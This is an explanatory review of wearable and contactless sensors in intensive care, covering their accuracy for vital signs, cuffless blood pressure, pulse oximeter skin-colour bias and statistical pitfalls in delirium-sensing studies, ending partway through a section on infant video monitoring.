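# Wearable and ambient sensing in intensive care: what it detects, how it fails, and the safety case for autonomous monitoring

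## Monitoring in intensive care and what new sensors add

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for people whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs have failed or may soon fail. Machines and drugs do part of the work of those organs, and staff watch patients closely enough to react within minutes. A bedside monitor continuously records heart rhythm, oxygen, blood pressure and breathing, but not whether the patient is in pain, confused, asleep or moving. Staff check for these by hand, in some cases only once or twice a day.

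Over the past twenty years, researchers have tried to fill these gaps with pervasive sensing, the continuous collection of data by wearable sensors on the patient or ambient sensors in the room, such as cameras and sound meters. In autonomous monitoring, software also assesses the patient continuously, without a person starting or checking each assessment. How far such software can safely guide treatment depends on several kinds of evidence, and most of the evidence covers only some of the steps between a sensor reading and its effect on the patient.

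### The bed, the monitor and the nurse

The National Office of Clinical Audit's *Irish National ICU Audit Summary Report 2024* lists common reasons for admission in Ireland in 2024, which were respiratory failure, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), cancer, trauma, cardiac arrest and recovery from surgery. The average stay was 5.5 days, and 31% of patients had sepsis when they arrived. Public Health Scotland's *Audit of critical care in NHS Scotland* (2026) counted 16,555 admissions in 2025 to ICUs and to units that combine intensive with high-dependency care, with a mortality of 11.6%.

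Intensive care patients have a nurse close by. In the UK, the Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine and Intensive Care Society's *Guidelines for the Provision of Intensive Care Services* (2026) require at least one registered nurse for each patient at the highest level of care, and one for every two patients at the level below. On a general ward, staff may take observations only every four hours, according to *A Wearable Morphic Sensor for Unobtrusive Heart Rate and Respiratory Rate Monitoring*. Evidence that a wearable improves on four-hourly ward observations therefore does not show that it improves on a bedside nurse and monitor.

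*Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring with a Wireless and Wearable Earsensor* uses a conventional monitor as its reference. Electrodes on the chest record the heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which gives the heart rate. The monitor also passes a weak current through the chest and measures the breathing rate from changes in resistance, which rises as the lungs fill. A probe shines light through tissue, usually a fingertip, to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen.

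Staff measure blood pressure either with an arm cuff that inflates at intervals or with a catheter in an artery, which shows every beat. The European *ESICM guidelines on circulatory shock and hemodynamic monitoring* call for the catheter when a patient in shock (a failing circulation) does not respond to initial treatment or needs an infusion of drugs that raise blood pressure. For patients ventilated through a breathing tube, the UK guidelines also require a continuous trace of exhaled carbon dioxide.

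Intensive care monitoring produces a great deal of data. *Feasibility of a German High-Frequency Neonatal and Pediatric Intensive Care Dataset* describes a system in a children's unit in Aachen that stores the ECG at 500 samples a second and the arterial pressure wave at 125. Nurses in the ICU studied in *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring* verified and charted vital signs once an hour. At the Aachen rate, one ECG channel would produce 1.8 million values in that hour.

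Much less is recorded about the rest of the patient's condition. Davoudi, Shickel and colleagues (2022) write in *Potentials and Challenges of Pervasive Sensing in the Intensive Care Unit* that nurses repeatedly assess pain, agitation, consciousness and mobility by hand, and that the results depend on who is observing and how much time they have. Patients can rate their own pain if they can speak. Otherwise, the nurse scores signs such as a grimace or tense muscles. Nurses use similar scales for sedation, from combative to unrousable, and for mobility, from lying still to walking. The standard sleep test is hard to keep up through an ICU stay because it needs electrodes on the scalp, near the eyes and on the chin, as well as someone to interpret the traces.

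Delirium is the hardest of these to detect with periodic checks. It is an acute disturbance of attention and awareness that comes and goes over hours. Some patients become agitated, while others become quiet. Up to 74% of ventilated patients have it, according to the Intensive Care Society's *Guidance for Delirium in the critically ill patient* (2025), and staff often miss it.

The usual bedside test for delirium is the Confusion Assessment Method for the ICU, or CAM-ICU, which works even for patients who cannot talk. The nurse first checks whether the patient's mental state has changed from its baseline or fluctuated over the past day. The nurse then tests attention, typically by reading out ten letters and asking the patient to squeeze a hand at every A. The test is positive if both findings are abnormal and the patient also has either an altered level of consciousness or disorganised thinking.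 The Intensive Care Society's *Delirium in the critically ill patient* makes daily screening with CAM-ICU or a similar tool compulsory and recommends screening at each change of nursing shift, which still leaves many hours between tests.

### What the new sensors physically measure

An accelerometer is a chip that measures acceleration along three axes. When the body is at rest, the chip measures only gravity, which gives the tilt of the chest or limb. Movement adds quick changes to this signal. Most studies put the device on the wrist, and some on the ankle, thigh or chest. Its readings don't show whether the patient lifted an arm or a nurse lifted it during a wash. The usual software treats stillness as sleep, and Davoudi and colleagues note that it overestimates sleep in ICU patients, who lie still for much of the day.

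An adhesive patch contains several sensors. *Wearable devices for patient monitoring in the intensive care unit* (Angelucci, Greco and colleagues, 2025) reviews devices including the VitalPatch, which combines a single-channel ECG with an accelerometer and reports heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. Some patches infer breathing from changes in the height of ECG beats as the chest moves. Others measure it by passing a current through the chest, as the bedside monitor does.

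The optical pulse sensor, or photoplethysmograph, shines light into the skin and measures how much is reflected or passes through. Each pulse brings more blood, which absorbs more light, so the pulse rate can be measured from the regular dips in the signal. Comparing the absorption of red and infrared light gives oxygen saturation. ICU finger probes already work this way, but the newer sensors are worn on the wrist or in the ear and are not wired to the monitor. With an ECG added, software can also measure how long each pulse takes to travel from the heart to the sensor and use that time to estimate blood pressure. This method needs initial calibration, and Angelucci and colleagues judge it not yet accurate enough for clinical use.

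Colour cameras record reflected light, and depth cameras record the distance to each point in a scene. Software can use colour images to classify posture, track facial movements associated with pain, or estimate the pulse from faint changes in skin colour. It first has to find the patient among staff, visitors and equipment, and oxygen masks and breathing tubes hide much of the face. Depth images show bodies as shapes, so they reveal less about who people are. Davoudi and colleagues describe depth-camera systems that recognised staff moving a patient into or out of a bed or chair without identifying the patient.

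Radar sends out radio waves and compares the returning wave with the one it sent. If the chest moves 0.1 mm closer, the path there and back shortens by 0.2 mm. At 120 GHz, the frequency used in *A dataset of 120 GHz millimeter-wave radar vital signals*, the wavelength is 2.5 mm, so this movement shifts the returning wave by 8% of a cycle, or about 29 degrees. Breathing moves the chest by millimetres, and the heartbeat moves it by fractions of a millimetre. Radar can therefore detect both, even through a blanket, but it also picks up a patient shifting in bed or a visitor leaning over.

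Sound meters measure sound pressure in decibels, and light meters measure the light falling on a surface in lux. Both record conditions in the room that may disturb sleep, not the state of the patient. A plain sound level meter does not store speech, unlike a microphone that records audio.

### From a reading to a response

Pressure injuries form when a patient lies too long on one part of the body and the skin and the tissue beneath it break down. To prevent them, the standard of care in the ICU is to reposition a patient in bed every two hours, by at least 20 degrees. Angelucci and colleagues describe the LEAF system, which tracks this repositioning with a sensor on the chest.

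1. Sense: the sensor registers the direction of gravity.
2. Clean the signal: software has to separate a change of position from a cough or a knock to the bed.
3. Interpret: it works out whether the patient has turned far enough, and how long ago.
4. Alert: a central display updates every ten seconds and flags a patient who is overdue.
5. Respond: a nurse turns the patient.

In a randomised trial by Pickham and colleagues, 0.7% of patients whose nurses had the sensor system developed a pressure injury in the ICU, against 2.3% under standard care. The benefit came from nurses turning patients. The trial measured the combined effect of the sensor and the nurses' response on pressure injuries, which few studies of ICU sensors do.

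A patient benefits only if all five steps work, and the early ones often fail. When a Vietnamese team tried wearables on critically ill patients with tetanus, 76% of the data from the wrist-worn optical sensor was unusable, compared with about 1% from the standard monitor. Even if each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds only 59% of the time.

Research has concentrated on whether wearables help staff recognise deterioration early, meaning a worsening that needs a prompt response. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review covering adult inpatient care, found 39 studies of this question, 33 of which reported a positive effect. Earlier recognition is useful, but it changes the outcome only if it leads to earlier treatment.

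### Four degrees of autonomy

Software can stop at different points along this chain and leave the rest to staff. Glucose control is a good example because the same sensor can be used wherever the software stops. Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar. Insulin lowers it, but too much lowers it dangerously. A continuous glucose monitor, a small electrochemical sensor under the skin, takes a reading every minute or so.

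At the lowest degree, the system informs: it shows the reading and its trend on a screen, and the nurse decides what they mean. At the second, it alerts the nurse by sounding a warning when glucose drops below a limit. At the third, it calculates and recommends a new insulin rate, which the nurse accepts or changes. At the fourth, it acts by changing the pump's rate on its own, which engineers call closed-loop control.

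Suppose the glucose sensor has drifted and reads 12 mmol/L when the true value is 4, near the bottom of the normal range. Angelucci and colleagues list drift among the causes of large errors in these devices. If the system only informs, the nurse sees a misleading number, and the next routine blood sample will probably reveal the error. If it alerts, the low-glucose alarm stays silent as the true value falls, which is most dangerous on a unit where staff take fewer blood samples because they trust the alarm. If it recommends treatment, it proposes more insulin for a patient who needs less. The nurse can refuse, but after accepting fifty sound recommendations has little reason to question the next one. If it acts, it gives the insulin and may give more at the following cycle because the reading stays high.

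As a monitoring system becomes more autonomous, its errors reach the patient sooner and fewer people have a chance to catch them. But a closed loop also removes the delay that occurs when the nurse is busy with another emergency, so it should be compared with the care that real units deliver, including overnight. So far, most pervasive sensing in the ICU only gives staff information or, at most, alerts them.

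### Measuring how often a system is right

To measure a new system's errors, researchers need a reference standard, which is the measurement or diagnosis they judge it against. In an invented example, a system warns of falls in blood oxygen. Researchers divide its recordings into 1,000 one-hour periods, and the reference standard shows a fall in 20 of them.

| | Oxygen fell | Oxygen did not fall | Total |
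|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true events that the system detects, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of event-free periods in which it stays silent, here 931 of 980, or 95%. The nurse who hears the alarm cares about the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, which is 18 of 67, or 27%. Most alarms are false because event-free periods vastly outnumber periods with events, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If oxygen fell in 200 of the 1,000 periods, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 82%. The PPV from a study full of very sick patients will therefore be higher than the PPV on a unit where events are rarer. When false alarms dominate, staff respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm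 fatigue.

Many models produce a risk score, and an alarm sounds when the score passes a chosen threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises performance without fixing that threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the event above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients with the event score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.3, the model ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly and the AUC is 0.75. Because the AUC does not depend on how common the event is, a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare.

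Weaknesses in the reference standard affect all these figures. If nurses test for delirium at eight in the morning and eight in the evening, a study may count a camera's correct detection of an episode at three as a false positive.

### From evidence to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It has to cover each step from sensor to response, at the degree of autonomy the hospital intends.

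No single type of study can supply all the evidence needed. Accuracy studies compare a sensor with a reference to check whether its readings are correct. Observational studies test whether sensors in working ICUs can capture movement, faces, noise and light, and whether the results track the patient's condition. Alarm records from monitors already in use show how often warnings are false and how often patients deteriorate without one. Prediction studies run models on stored data to see whether they could have given warning of an event. Simulations, surveys and interviews examine how staff respond to warnings and what patients and families think of the sensors. Trials test whether patients fare better. Approval files and standards show what regulators accepted as proof, and post-sale reports show which faults appeared once hospitals were using the device.

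## Accuracy studies: how well wearable and contactless sensors measure vital signs

In an accuracy study, a patient wears the new sensor while a reference device that doctors trust records the same vital sign. Researchers pair the readings by time and subtract the reference reading from the sensor reading in each pair. The mean of these differences is the bias, which shows whether the sensor reads high or low on average. The standard deviation shows how much the differences vary.

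Researchers use these two numbers to calculate the 95% limits of agreement, which are the bias plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between the limits. A single reading can stand in for the reference if this range is narrow, but not if it is wide, even when the bias is tiny.

### How a bias of zero can mislead

Suppose a wearable estimates mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, in five patients who also have a catheter in an artery. The figures are invented and in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

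| Patient | Catheter | Wearable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 76 | +16 |
| B | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| D | 90 | 82 | −8 |
| E | 100 | 84 | −16 |

The differences cancel out, so the bias is zero. Their standard deviation is 12.6 mmHg, which puts the limits of agreement at about −25 and +25 mmHg. Doctors treating shock commonly aim for a mean pressure of at least 65 mmHg. Patient A is below that and may need treatment at once, but the wearable reads 76, well above the target.

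This imaginary device pulls every reading towards the middle of the range, so its errors are largest for the patients in most danger. Ordinary arm cuffs also overestimate low pressures and underestimate high ones when compared with a catheter, according to the review *Can Currently Available Non-invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Monitors Replace Invasive Measurement*.

### NIGHTINGALE: five vital signs from one wearable

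Few wearables measure a full set of vital signs, so five European university hospitals used EU funding to have companies build one. The device from this programme, NIGHTINGALE, weighs 90 grams and sits on the chest, where it records an ECG and breathing. A clip on the ear measures oxygen saturation and provides the optical signal used to estimate blood pressure, and a probe in the armpit measures temperature.

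*Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring* (Breteler, Leigard and colleagues, 2025) compared a wearable sensor with bedside monitors at four hospitals. Both systems monitored 70 patients for a total of 3,212 hours in intensive care, high-dependency or recovery units after major surgery. The reference measurements came from the bedside monitor's ECG, its chest-impedance or carbon dioxide measurement of breathing, its pulse oximeter, an arterial catheter and a bladder thermometer. Treating staff could not see the wearable's data.

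| Vital sign | Patients | Bias | 95% limits of agreement | Acceptable error, set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 70 | 0.0 | −6.5 to 7.1 | 5, or 10% if greater |
| Breathing rate (breaths/min) | 67 | 1.5 | −6.0 to 8.9 | 3, or 10% if greater |
| Oxygen saturation (percentage points) | 66 | 0.4 | −6.7 to 7.6 | 2 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 64 | 8.9 | −30.3 to 54.0 | 10 |
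| Temperature (°C) | 36 | −0.6 | −1.8 to 1.2 | 1 |

In their text, Breteler and colleagues report narrower limits than these, such as −3.5 to 3.4 for heart rate, from a statistical model that adjusts for each patient's baseline and average. A nurse looking at one reading can't make that adjustment, so the wider limits are the better guide to bedside use.

Heart rate readings were good on either calculation, but breathing rate readings were less reliable. The researchers sorted the breathing rate readings by how a doctor might have responded to them. Of these, 92.0% would have led to adequate treatment decisions and 5.0% would have prompted unnecessary treatment. Another 2.1%, or about 30 readings a day at one reading a minute, fell in a zone for potentially dangerous failures to notice very slow or fast breathing.

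The wearable did not measure blood pressure accurately. Its limits of agreement were so wide that a reading of 75 mmHg could correspond to a true pressure anywhere from 21 to 105 mmHg. Three patients in Leuven, whose readings averaged 40 mmHg too high, account for part of the bias. Excluding them would not make the device accurate, because the limits in Utrecht still ran from −31.9 to 34.6 mmHg, even though the bias there was only 1.3 mmHg.

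Even the good results are much better evidence about stable patients than about deteriorating ones. To remove movement artefacts, the team smoothed the data with a 15-minute moving median. With one value a minute, this removes any event that lasts seven minutes or less, so a five-minute collapse in blood pressure would disappear from the comparison whether or not the wearable had detected it. Abnormal values were also scarce because staff in these units treat them quickly. Few oxygen readings, for example, were below 95%.

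Some of the disagreement may come from the hospitals' own monitors, which are made by different manufacturers. The wearable's oxygen readings averaged 1.6 points above the monitor's in Utrecht and 1.0 point below the monitor's in Stockholm.

### Blood pressure without a cuff or catheter

Most cuffless devices, including NIGHTINGALE's, estimate blood pressure from how quickly the pulse reaches the finger or ear. Arteries stiffen as pressure rises, which makes the pulse travel faster. According to *Wearable devices in the management of hypertension*, most cuffless devices need recalibrating after the initial calibration.

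In intensive care, arteries also tighten and relax for other reasons, including the drugs patients receive to support their circulation, so a calibration can go out of date within minutes. Abiri, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Intra-beat biomarker for accurate continuous non-invasive blood pressure monitoring*, recount tests of two widely cited timing formulas. One needed recalibration every four minutes, and the other needed it every 45 seconds to stay within a common American accuracy guideline, which allows an average error of 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. That guideline is quite loose for this purpose, since an unbiased device with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg has limits of agreement of nearly ±16 mmHg.

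Abiri and colleagues' own method uses the shape of a single pulse wave, measuring the time from its peak to the following trough. In surgical patients, its readings stayed close to the catheter's for up to 20 minutes without recalibration. On optical recordings from 20 ICU patients, the systolic readings (the peak pressure in each beat) had limits of agreement of about ±6 mmHg, the best cuffless result in this group of studies. But every ICU recording was shorter than ten minutes, so drift had little time to develop.

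Other tests against arterial pressure have found poor accuracy. *Beat-to-beat blood pressure measurement using a cuffless device* (Moharram, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) reports a study that was stopped early because the device's bias was so large.

A study in Oslo produced results close to the invented example. Heimark, Bøtker-Rasmussen and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of non-invasive cuffless blood pressure in the intensive care unit*, fitted ICU patients with a chest belt and estimated their blood pressure using a timing formula derived from people in the general population during exercise. In the 25 patients they analysed, the systolic bias was −0.2 mmHg, with limits of agreement from −21.5 to 21.1 mmHg.

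The correlation between belt and catheter was 0.91 when all patients were pooled, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 0.23 within individual patients. The pooled figure is higher because it also reflects differences between patients. The team had calibrated the belt against each patient's catheter for three minutes, so its readings were higher in patients with higher pressure. That alone produces a strong pooled correlation, even if the belt barely follows the changes within a patient that monitoring is meant to detect.

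The timing formula did worst when blood pressure fell while heart rate rose, a typical pattern in bleeding and sepsis. Heimark and colleagues also trained a separate machine-learning model for each patient on the first half of that patient's catheter data. These models raised the within-patient correlation to 0.39 and got the direction of change right in three of four episodes with this pattern. They would probably be of little use in a hospital, because training them takes hours of catheter data from patients who must therefore already have a catheter.

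#### MOSAIC: rebuilding the arterial wave

MOSAIC, a system from Johns Hopkins, attempts to reconstruct the whole pressure wave that a catheter would record, which is harder than estimating two numbers per beat. The wave's shape helps doctors judge the circulation and adjust drugs. MOSAIC uses five-second segments of an ECG from a chest sensor and an optical pulse signal from a finger sensor. The ECG marks when each beat starts, and the optical signal traces the arriving pulse. A neural network, trained on simultaneous catheter recordings, estimates the pressure wave from each pair of signals. It also gives a confidence range, which could warn a nurse not to rely on a doubtful estimate.

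epocrates' *Wearables, AI closely track arterial BP in ICU* (2026), a synopsis of the August 2026 paper, gives an average error of 6.42 mmHg overall, 6.21 for systolic pressure and 3.41 for diastolic pressure, the lowest point between beats. These are average sizes of error regardless of sign, so high and low readings cannot cancel as they do in a bias. A version that used signals from hospital-grade monitors did only slightly better, so the wearable sensors are probably not what holds the system back.

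The model accounted for about 73% of the variation in the catheter signal. Pressure rises and falls by tens of mmHg in every heartbeat, and much of the 73% comes from reproducing this rhythm. A gradual drop in pressure over ten minutes contributes far less to the variation, so the 73% doesn't show that the model would track such a drop well.

A small average error also doesn't show that the system catches sudden falls in blood pressure. A model could misread systolic pressure by 5 mmHg for 95% of the time and by 30 mmHg during the 5% when the patient's pressure has collapsed. Its average error would be 6.25 mmHg, almost the same as MOSAIC's. It is still unknown whether MOSAIC detects dangerous swings, and that matters more to patients than its average error.

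The test was also lenient. Of 66 patients enrolled, 28 contributed usable data, and only recordings that passed quality checks counted. The 15,489 pieces total less than 22 hours, or about 46 minutes per patient. The researchers call the results an upper bound on performance and are running a larger study meant to include the full range of conditions on a working unit.

#### The Utah watch

A smartwatch from the University of Utah measures changes in the wrist's electrical resistance instead of pulse timing. Steel electrodes on its back pass an imperceptible current through the wrist. As each pulse arrives, the artery widens and the red blood cells line up with the flow, so the blood conducts better and resistance drops. The change was only about 0.03 ohms out of 24 in the patients tested.

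A neural network converts this signal into pressure and blood velocity. Training penalizes outputs that break the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are applied here to flow in an elastic tube. This steers the network away from physically impossible answers but doesn't ensure correct ones, because many different pressures are physically possible for a given wrist.

The University of Utah announced in 2026 that the team had tested the watch on 150 people, including patients in intensive care. The preprint, *Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models* (Crandall, Schuessler and colleagues, 2026), included three intensive care patients, and its main error figures come from the healthy volunteers and outpatients. The team compared the watch with a finger cuff rather than a catheter. Finger cuffs also have errors, and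 a meta-analysis that compared them with catheters found limits of agreement of −13.1 to 21 mmHg for mean pressure.

For outpatients, the watch's systolic bias was −0.46 mmHg, with limits from −22.3 to 21.4. The "calibration-free" label needs qualifying, because the researchers trained the network on about 90% of each person's recordings and tested it on the rest. When they added six patients whom they had kept out of training to the test, the limits widened to −30.7 and 35.8, and the share of variation in systolic pressure that the model explained fell from 77% to 33%. The typical error was above 21 mmHg for two of the six.

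Crandall and colleagues acknowledge that the model "struggles with generalization" to new people, which would include every new ICU patient. The term "calibration-free" no longer appeared in the title or abstract when the work was published in *Nature Communications* as *Cuffless hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models* (2026).

### Breathing rate and its weak references

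Nurses typically measure breathing rate by counting breaths for 30 seconds and doubling the result, or by counting for 15 seconds and multiplying by four. One miscounted breath therefore changes the rate by two or four breaths a minute. The count also covers only a small part of each hour, and patients who notice they are being watched may breathe differently. When a sensor disagrees with such a count, there is no way to tell which is wrong.

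Electronic references solve only part of this. The usual bedside method, which measures the chest's electrical resistance, responds to movement and talking as well as to breathing, and Breteler and colleagues warn against treating it as a gold standard. It also registers chest movement rather than airflow, so it may keep counting breaths when a patient's airway is blocked but the chest is still moving. Exhaled carbon dioxide is a better check because it shows that gas is leaving the lungs, but a patient without a breathing tube has to keep a sampling line in place at the nose or mouth.

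In an earlier study reviewed by Angelucci and colleagues, two adhesive patches agreed poorly with ordinary ICU monitors on breathing rate. One patch, which estimated the rate from the ECG and chest movement, had a bias of 4.4 breaths a minute and limits of agreement from −5.8 to 14.7. If it reads a normal-looking 20, the true rate could be as low as 5 or as high as 26. The other measured chest resistance, as the monitors do, and had limits from −8.5 to 6.9. Some of that spread surely comes from the monitors' own error. A study could find out how much by recording two reference measurements at once and reporting how far they disagree, which is the least error to expect from any new sensor.

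### Cameras and radar

Contactless sensors avoid wires and adhesive, and patients can't pull them off. In one of the more informative tests of cameras in adult intensive care, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2022, Jorge and colleagues filmed 15 patients recovering from surgery in Oxford. Their software estimated heart rate from faint colour changes in the skin, and also estimated breathing rate from the video. The average error was 2.5 beats a minute for heart rate and 2.4 breaths a minute for breathing rate.

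Those errors are small enough to be useful, at least for heart rate. But the software could produce a heart rate for only 53% of the valid video and a breathing rate for 63%. A camera loses the signal when the patient turns away, a blanket covers the skin or a nurse leans across the bed. That coverage could be useful as a supplement to spot checks on a ward. In an ICU, where wired monitors rarely lose the signal, a camera that replaced them would give no reading for much of the day.

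Unlike cameras, radar needs neither light nor bare skin, but it still has to pick out the heartbeat from the much larger movement of breathing. Much of the testing has involved volunteers who lie still and breathe quietly. In ventilated patients, the machine moves the chest, so radar may measure the ventilator's rate accurately but show little about the patient's own effort to breathe.

### Lost signals and missing patients

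Published accuracy figures describe only the readings left after processing. The Oslo study's figures cover 25 of its 44 patients, and MOSAIC's leave out more than half of its patients. The wrist sensors in the Vietnamese tetanus study lost three-quarters of their data. NIGHTINGALE's losses are less obvious. Its Utrecht patients wore both systems for 936 hours, or about 56,000 minutes. The researchers obtained 33,909 matched heart-rate readings, enough to cover 60% of those minutes, and 22,993 matched oxygen readings, enough for 41%. Either device could have caused a gap.

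Gaps in the data are more likely when a patient is moving or has poor circulation. Movement corrupts optical signals, so an agitated patient pulling at a tube yields less data than a sleeping one. In shock, the body narrows the blood vessels of the skin to protect the vital organs, and drugs that raise blood pressure may narrow them further. This leaves the sensor with little pulse to measure when staff most need a reading.

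A loose sensor can be worse than one that stops reporting, because it may produce a believable number. NIGHTINGALE's armpit probe repeatedly lost contact with the skin, causing false drops in temperature. Before the analysis, the researchers deleted all temperatures below 34 °C, along with oxygen saturations below 50% and heart rates above 250. That is reasonable for cleaning a dataset, but in live monitoring a reading of 33 °C could come from a loose probe or a dangerously cold patient, and automatic deletion would hide both.

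Averages can also hide failures at the extremes. Angelucci and colleagues describe a test of a Fitbit wristband in 50 stable ICU patients, in which the median difference from the ECG was one beat a minute. In a study of patients after critical illness, the same model had a specificity of 98.8% for a fast heart rate but a sensitivity of only 69.5%.

NIGHTINGALE excluded anyone unable to give consent, and the Oslo study required a signature, which rules out many people who arrive unconscious or confused. The Oslo study also excluded patients with irregular heart rhythms, and only two of its 25 patients were receiving drugs to raise their blood pressure. These exclusions are understandable for ethical and technical reasons, but they leave the accuracy of most of these devices least certain in the sickest patients, for whom an autonomous system would have the most to do.

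### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

The best-documented bias of the pulse oximeter, a standard ICU device, is that it tends to read too high in people with darker skin. The device converts light absorption to oxygen saturation, and manufacturers set that conversion using volunteers whose arterial blood they also sample. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light too.

Jubran and Tobin reported in 1990 that pulse oximeters were less reliable in Black ventilated patients. The problem drew wide attention only in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They measured how often the oximeter read 92 to 96% when a blood sample taken within minutes showed a true saturation below 88%. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of the 92 to 96% readings in Black patients and 3.6% of those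 in White patients. In intensive care patients from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

Doctors often aim for a saturation in that same 92 to 96% range, so the error can lead them to leave oxygen unchanged in a patient who needs more. In 2022, Gottlieb and colleagues found signs of this in a Boston ICU database. Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received less supplemental oxygen than White patients, and differences in oximeter error statistically explained the gap. Both this study and Sjoding's used recorded race or ethnicity, which is only a rough stand-in for skin colour.

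Since 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advised clinicians to treat an oximeter reading as an estimate and, where possible, to rely on trends rather than fixed thresholds. Alarms, however, usually use fixed thresholds. Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, a manufacturer could test an oximeter on as few as ten people, two of them with dark skin. Draft guidance from January 2025 would raise the minimum to 150 people and require a spread of measured skin tones.

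In studies of new wearables, the choice of reference matters more for oxygen saturation than for any other vital sign. NIGHTINGALE compared its ear sensor with the hospitals' pulse oximeters, which work on the same optical principle. If both read four percentage points too high in a patient with dark skin, they would appear to agree perfectly, and only arterial blood samples would reveal the error.

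## Observational studies of movement, faces, noise and light in the ICU

Restlessness, facial expression and the number of people around a bed have no reference instrument, as heart rate has the ECG. Researchers therefore record patients during ordinary care, have people label samples of the recordings, and compare groups, most often patients with and without delirium. Because researchers don't control who becomes delirious or who gets a noisy room, the groups can differ in many ways besides the one under study.

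### The Florida pilot

*Intelligent ICU for Autonomous Patient Monitoring Using Pervasive Sensing and Deep Learning* (Davoudi, Malhotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a University of Florida pilot study that combined wearable and ambient sensors in one surgical ICU room. Patients wore accelerometers on the wrist, arm and ankle. A camera filmed them at 15 frames a second, an iPod on the wall behind the bed measured sound levels, and a sensor next to it measured light. Recording lasted up to a week, and the researchers screened patients for delirium with the CAM-ICU once a day. They estimated the cost at under $300 a room.

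The team recruited 22 patients and kept 17, nine of whom had delirium on at least one day. To get a clean contrast, they compared four patients who were delirious throughout with eight who never were. They left out the five who were delirious on only some days, although a working monitor would have to detect such changes.

| Component | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | Find every face in the frame | Mean average precision 0.94 |
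| Face recognition | Pick out the patient's face | Mean average precision 0.82 in non-delirious patients, 0.75 in delirious patients |
| Facial movement | Read 15 muscle movements | Readable in 70.1% of frames |
| Posture | Tell lying, sitting and standing apart | F1 score 0.94 |
| Wrist movement | Count activity over 24 hours | Median 291 per minute on delirious days, 54 on other days |

Mean average precision and the F1 score both run from 0 to 1, and both are higher when software misses less and makes fewer false detections. The F1 score combines sensitivity with PPV.

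The posture score may overstate the software's accuracy. The training and test sets shared no frames or days of data, but the same patient could appear in both. The training set also included acted scenes, which supplied enough examples of each posture. The recognition scores are more worrying because the camera recognised delirious patients less reliably than the others, though with so few patients the difference may be due to chance.

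Recognising expressions was harder than finding faces. Ventilation equipment, bandages and visiting staff blocked the view, and the team used only daytime footage because the room was too dark at night. The software labelled an expression as pain when it found a particular set of facial movements, including a lowered brow, raised cheeks and closed eyes, regardless of how much pain the patient reported.

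Seven of the eight facial expressions the team looked for were less common in delirious patients. These patients also turned their heads less but moved their wrists more. At night their rooms were louder and brighter, and more people came in. Many of these comparisons had very small p-values.

### Millions of frames, twelve patients

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Davoudi and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for seven facial expressions, from an analysis of individual video frames. At 15 frames a second, a patient who frowns for one minute produces 900 frames of the same frown. A test that treats these frames as 900 separate pieces of evidence will find almost any difference significant.

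If each patient is counted once, a standard two-sided rank test on these 12 people cannot give a p-value below 0.001. There are 495 ways to pick four patients out of 12. Even if all four delirious patients frowned more than all eight of the others, the most extreme ordering possible, the p-value would be 2/495, or about 0.004.

When each patient supplies a huge number of frames, the equivalent number of independent observations is roughly the number of patients divided by the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between them. The 2.2 million readable frames from 12 patients are therefore equivalent to about 24 independent observations if that share is a half, or about 120 if it is a tenth.

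The wrist comparison used days instead of frames, with 6 delirious days against 15 others. This is better, but it still counts some patients more than once. The team calculated 15 measures for each of the three accelerometers, and about two of those 45 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if nothing differed. Eight wrist measures did, and no arm or ankle measures did. Eight is more than chance would suggest, but several of them are versions of the same quantity, such as average activity by day, by night and over 24 hours.

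The two groups differed in ways that no analysis could have removed. All four delirious patients received tube feeding through the night, while only half of the others had orders for tube feeding. The pumps and the nurses who tend them may have caused some of the extra noise, light and traffic. The analysis also did not account for sedatives and painkillers, which affect movement, sleep and delirium.

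The median APACHE II severity score was 35.5 in the delirious group and 20.5 in the other group, although the SOFA severity score was slightly lower in the delirious patients. Davoudi and colleagues report that neither difference was statistically significant, but the sample was too small for this to show that the groups were alike.

Repeated recordings of the same people can also inflate accuracy figures, as they did for the Utah watch. Gleason, Richter and colleagues (2024) measured this effect unusually clearly in *Detection of neurologic changes in critically ill infants using deep learning*, using 4,705 hours of video from 115 infants under a year old at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. One model marked up to 14 points on each infant's body, such as the shoulders and feet, and a second used the movement of those points to estimate the state of the infant's brain. For the reference standard,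 a specialist checked electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, for signs of cerebral dysfunction.

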